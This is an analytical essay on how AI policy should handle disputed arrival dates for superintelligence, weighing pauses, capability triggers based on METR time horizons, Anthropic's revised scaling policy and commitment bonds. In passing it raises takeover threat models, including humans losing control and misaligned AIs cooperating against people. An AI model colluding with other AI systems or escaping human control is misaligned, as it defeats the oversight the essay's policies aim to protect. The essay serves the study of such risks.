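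Ord prefers a portfolio in which somebody prepares for each plausible period and people with a rare chance to build something over a decade don't abandon it. He thinks governments still give far too little attention to early arrival. He suspects that the AI safety community gives it too much and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date, but says he can't be sure without seeing the whole portfolio. *Timelines to what?* guesses that the field now divides its effort roughly 44, 24, 19 and 13%.

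## What should AI policy do when the arrival date is disputed?

Researchers can each pick a date to work towards, but a law or treaty applies to everyone, including people who think it is far too early for one. The most contested measure in AI policy is a pause in developing more capable systems. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about a pause in their November 2026 conversation with Patel, though they agreed on more than Patel had expected.

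Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at 10 to 20%. Both think even the lower estimate is high enough that the world needs a sensible plan. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if safe superintelligence will require some kind of global treaty. But Kokotajlo thinks humans will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

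### How much of the dispute is about dates?

The benefit of pausing now instead of later can be written roughly as

*p* × *d* × *r*

Here *p* is the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, *d* is the chance that humans lose control if it happens, and *r* is the share of that danger that a pause now would remove and a later pause would not. Only *p* is a forecast of a date. The table uses 55% and 15% as the two men's forecasts of *p*. The values of *d* and *r* are invented for illustration.

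| Chance of an explosion (*p*) | Chance of losing control (*d*) | Share removed only by pausing now (*r*) | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 30% | 9.9 points |
| 15% | 60% | 30% | 2.7 points |
| 55% | 5% | 30% | 0.8 points |
| 55% | 60% | 0% | None |

The benefit of pausing now falls to about a quarter if we use Erdil's forecast instead of Kokotajlo's. It falls to a twelfth if we expect AIs to treat people well, and to zero if we believe a later pause would work just as well. So someone who accepts Kokotajlo's dates but trusts the AIs has less reason to pause than someone who accepts Erdil's dates but doesn't trust them.

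The two men do disagree about *d*. An important crux in their conversation was how AIs that far outnumber and outthink humans would treat people, and how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice. A better forecast of the date would not settle either question.

The newest evidence about *p* covers only part of it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's November findings about Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, which refutes the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any speedup, but the shortage could still slow progress later. Erdil could therefore accept earlier automation and keep much of his doubt about an acceleration to superintelligence.

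As for *r*, *AI pause the case for ASAP* lists the usual reasons for pausing later and questions all of them. The first is that more advanced models would help with safety research during the pause. Another is that the public may tolerate only a few months of pausing in total, and might turn against AI safety if a pause ended with no danger in sight. The last is that the models aren't dangerous yet. Only the last is about dates. Gan's model of a pause shows that the first can be right under some assumptions. The claims about the public are guesses about politics. A first pause might use up support for a second, or it might give officials practice at organising one.

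Waiting could also remove the option of pausing. In an interview from the same month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues that AI companies' security is too weak for them to slow down safely later. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back, he thinks there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. He wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, even though he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at only about one in three on the current path.

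How long such a pause would last depends on the conditions for ending it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, understands Christiano to want alignment methods ready as well. Auditors can inspect a company's security, but nobody has an agreed test for whether people could control a superintelligence. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of achieving that control.

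### Acting before the evidence is in

The evidence will be much better by the end of 2027, but if Kokotajlo is right, a government that waits for it will act too late. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then, while Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on the large online shop Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an *evidence dilemma*. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared for a risk that emerges quickly. The panel describes two partial remedies: rules that trigger safeguards when new evidence appears, and rules that make developers show a model is safe before they release it. Under the second kind, developers must delay a release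 until they have the evidence. This can also hold back a safe model for a long time, and it does nothing about dangers that arise inside a company before release.

Sarma and colleagues compare the risk of not preparing for an early date with the cost of preparing too soon. (Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, directed by RAND researchers.) If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for testing laboratories, technical staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

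However, money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones. Badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source developers and hinder defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can justify almost any precaution by appealing to catastrophe.

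Policymakers can avoid that last problem by counting only the harm a measure would prevent, as with reserve vaccine capacity. A rule that costs $50 billion and would prevent $200 billion of harm if powerful AI came soon is worth having if the chance of AI coming soon is above 25%. But a catastrophe, however likely or severe, doesn't justify a rule that would prevent none of the harm.

### Different triggers for different policies

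Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on dates. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination should be worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology. Other policies make sense only on one timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if it comes early or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it comes late. Officials who choose either of these should say which timeline they are relying on and plan when to reconsider.

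They also match each area of policy to the kind of evidence that should set it in motion:

| Area | When to act | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When an AI shows a dangerous capability | Access to unreleased models, and staff able to test them |
| Research, talent and infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Steady funding |
| Jobs and welfare | When job losses, wage changes or productivity shifts appear | Money and laws for unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits |

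For security, Sarma and colleagues would assume the earlier of the plausible dates, because a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if it isn't on sale. They reason that building a testing laboratory too soon does much less harm than missing a dangerous capability.

Labour policy can wait for measured effects only if those effects build up over years. If AI automated a large share of office work quickly, retraining might fail because there would be no comparable jobs to retrain for. Passing laws and setting up their administration takes years, so a government has to build its welfare systems before the job losses come. It would start preparing now and use a trigger based on measured effects to decide when to spend money.

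Steady support for innovation is the least convincing of the three because it still depends on *d*, even though it doesn't depend on the date. It avoids the waste of starting and stopping research programmes whenever forecasts change. But Sarma and colleagues write about keeping America's lead in AI, and someone who shares Kokotajlo's fears would see faster American progress as part of the danger.

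The same problem affects proposals from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 468*. They include extending the American lead, to give the country more time to manage automated AI research, and creating the option of international cooperation. Kokotajlo and Erdil both worry that hostility towards China would make a treaty harder to reach, so a government that pursued its lead aggressively could destroy that option.

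### Safety work that is ready at any time

Google DeepMind's researchers had to decide what to work on without knowing when powerful AI would arrive. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they say that arrival by 2030 is plausible, so their approach should be "anytime", a term from computing for an algorithm that gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped. They concentrate on safeguards that engineers could quickly add to the way companies train and run models today.

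Being ready at any time can mean having less safety if AI arrives later. Suppose one programme produces 12 units of safety each year, and a more ambitious one produces nothing for six years and then 100 units. If AI arrives in year 3, the first has produced 36 units and the second none. If it arrives in year 6, the first has produced 72 and the second 100. If these are the only possible dates, the first programme is better only when the chance of arrival in year 3 is above about 44%. Someone with Kokotajlo's odds would choose it, but someone with Erdil's would not. A company with enough researchers could run both programmes, but it would still have to decide how to divide the researchers between them.

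*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts slower change and recommends *resilience*, which means making society better at absorbing harm from AI whatever form it takes. Examples include strengthening cyber defences, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents. The paper favours this over restricting who may build powerful AI, which it argues would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if the restrictions failed.

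Much of this would also help if the early forecasts are right. But resilience depends on defenders learning from each attack before a stronger one comes. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan accepts that his position assumes both that defences can keep up if people build them step by step and that a clear warning will come before it is too late. The other speaker objects that defenders may not be able to use some AIs to check others, because misaligned AIs could cooperate against people. An intelligence explosion would also leave less time between attacks. Resilience is therefore a good plan for a gradual arrival at any date, but a weaker one for a sudden arrival, even one as late as 2045.

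Companies may not prepare enough on their own. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and include little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Everyone benefits from being ready, but the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for spare capacity.

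### How early must an AI trigger fire?

Planners could avoid arguing about dates by agreeing to act when AI reaches a certain capability, as London acts when the Thames reaches a certain height. METR's time horizon, the length of task that the best models can complete, is an obvious candidate. METR's earlier measurements showed it doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and a November update found some abilities still growing exponentially.

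If a rule takes two years to pass and enforce, a capability that doubles every four months will double six times before the rule takes effect. Work on the rule therefore has to begin by the time the capability reaches 1/64 of the dangerous level. For example, if AI becomes dangerous when it can do a month's software work (about 160 hours) on its own, work on the rule has to begin by the time AI can do 2.5 hours' work.

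| Doubling time | Trigger if the rule takes two years | Trigger if it takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 15 hours | 88 hours |
| 4 months | 2.5 hours | 57 hours |
| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | 1.6 hours | 51 hours |

The top row uses METR's original estimate of the doubling time, and the bottom row uses the rate in the title of *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about a later revision. Legislators who relied on the original estimate would have set the trigger at 15 hours. With a doubling time of four months, AI's time horizon would grow from 15 hours to 160 in less than 14 months, and the rule would arrive about ten months late.

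A trigger at 2.5 hours would already have fired by May 2026, when METR published its result for Mythos. Few legislators would have agreed to start writing emergency laws because a program could do a morning's work. The main political weakness of early triggers is that they have to fire while the technology still looks harmless, and people who expect a late date will see no emergency.

Small errors in the rate also matter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Even so, a doubling time 10% shorter or longer would change the factor of 64 to about 102 or 44. The time horizons were less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is an error of about five months at four months per doubling.

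The test may also measure the wrong thing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. At four months per doubling, those gaps amount to 20 or 21 months, nearly the whole time the rule needs. Models also did worse on METR's tests of judgement than on its coding tests. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Judgement of that kind may determine whether AI can direct research without people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

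If progress speeds up, a trigger set far ahead of the danger becomes almost useless. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Capability then grows by a factor of about 415 in two years, instead of 64, but by a factor of 2.9 in six months, instead of 2.8. So a government that fears acceleration would do better to shorten its lead time than to refine its forecast. It could pass the law and appoint the inspectors now, leaving only the order that brings the rule into force. With a lead time of six months, the trigger could be at about a third of the dangerous level, where people are much easier to persuade that the danger is real.

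### Who decides that a trigger has fired?

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider their assumptions if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks designed to last for years, and policy hardly changed. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and people dispute what it means when AI crosses it.

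That is a fair description of what has happened so far, but the debate takes time too. If officials spend a year debating whether the threshold matters, AI doubles three more times, and the trigger for a two-year rule has to be at 1/512 of the dangerous level instead of 1/64. A compromise would be a response that begins by default unless a named official publishes reasons for stopping it. Officials could still use their judgement, but the response would go ahead if they didn't reach a decision.

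Anthropic's policy now provides a test case. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the extra speed is plausibly due to AI. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

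According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that progress had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of 2 is well inside that range, so careful people can disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the same reason would apply to most evidence about a trigger of this kind.

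A trigger set at "researchers work twice as fast" would fire much earlier than one set at "progress is twice as fast". Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace requires something like a tenfold increase in researchers' effective labour, because they also need computing power and the easier discoveries run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase. On the simplest version of Cotra's assumptions, which leaves out the effect of harder discoveries, doubling research labour would raise the overall pace by only about 20 to 30%.

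### Do promises hold when they bind?

Anthropic made a different kind of commitment in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic (2026) dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

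Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could be less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes this and reports that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member said the company wanted to respond flexibly instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

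The argument about a lone pause may be correct, but competitors were an obvious possibility in 2023, when the promise was easy to make because the threshold was far away. Companies give up more by pausing as AI becomes more valuable, so a voluntary promise to pause is weakest when it is most needed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless.

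That last conclusion is too strong. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for published risk reports and external review, and METR's investigation shows that outsiders can learn something important from a company that gives them access. But a planner shouldn't treat any single clause as fixed. The company revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, about once every four months. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but a government counting on a particular clause to hold for two years should expect about six revisions to the policy in that time.

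Putting such policies into law solves only part of the problem. GovAI notes that the policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law makes large developers follow the safety framework they publish, but it lets them change that framework. A legislature that wants a pause to hold would have to write the condition for pausing into the law itself.

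Mengesha proposes making promises costly to break. A public authority would keep a registry of dangerous scenarios, and companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Some would post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. To work, the bond must be larger than the cost of keeping the promise divided by the chance that the authority notices a breach. If a pause would cost a company $5 billion and the authority would catch 80% of breaches, the bond must be more than $6.25 billion. Few companies would volunteer for that, so a law would probably have to require it.

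The registry might be useful even without bonds. In climate experiments that Mengesha cites, players who had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster stopped cooperating when they didn't know the threshold for avoiding it, because each doubted that the others would pay. Knowing what other companies intend to do would reduce that doubt. The registry would also partly answer Anthropic's objection, since a company could promise to pause if the rivals it named did too.

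### Are there measures that suit every date?

Sarma and colleagues' list of measures that suit any arrival date is a sensible place to start, but it doesn't avoid the dispute entirely. Testing laboratories and expert staff cost money, and the work needs some of the few specialists who could otherwise do safety research. If AI arrives late, a government has to keep funding the laboratories and staff through years in which they find little, as it does with reserve vaccine factories that sit idle.

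These preparations may also be too slow. Sarma and colleagues warn that many of them won't be ready if human-level AI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as some company leaders predict. An inspectorate that takes six years to set up, for example, won't help in 2028. A list of measures that is good on average across all dates can still contain almost nothing that helps in the next two years. For the earliest dates, the useful measures are those a government can complete in months, such as giving its existing testers access to unreleased models or requiring companies to improve their security.

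A list that everybody accepts may also leave out the measures with the largest effects. Suppose better testing would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point if AI comes early and by 3 if it comes late. An international slowdown would reduce the risk by 10 points if AI comes early, but if AI comes late, the slowdown would do economic and political damage as bad as 2 extra points of risk.

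| Chance that AI comes early | Expected gain from testing | Expected gain from a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.7 points | −0.2 points |
| 55% | 1.9 points | 4.6 points |

Both forecasters support testing, so a committee looking for agreement would recommend only testing. To the forecaster who puts the chance at 55%, that would give up most of the available benefit. The slowdown is worth having if the chance is above about 17%. That threshold is within Erdil's range of 10 to 20%, so on these invented figures even he might not be sure the slowdown was a mistake. The committee would do better to recommend testing and then argue about the slowdown separately.

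Policymakers could also prepare for a slowdown without deciding on one. Kokotajlo's group has published a proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and Rodriguez and Cox (2026) discussed it with him, including how the United States and China could agree to slow down. Negotiators could begin now on how each country would check the other's data centres, and companies could improve the security that Christiano thinks any later pause will need. Neither step commits anyone to a pause, so both are compatible with Erdil's view that it is too early for one. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, these preparations may not be finished in time.
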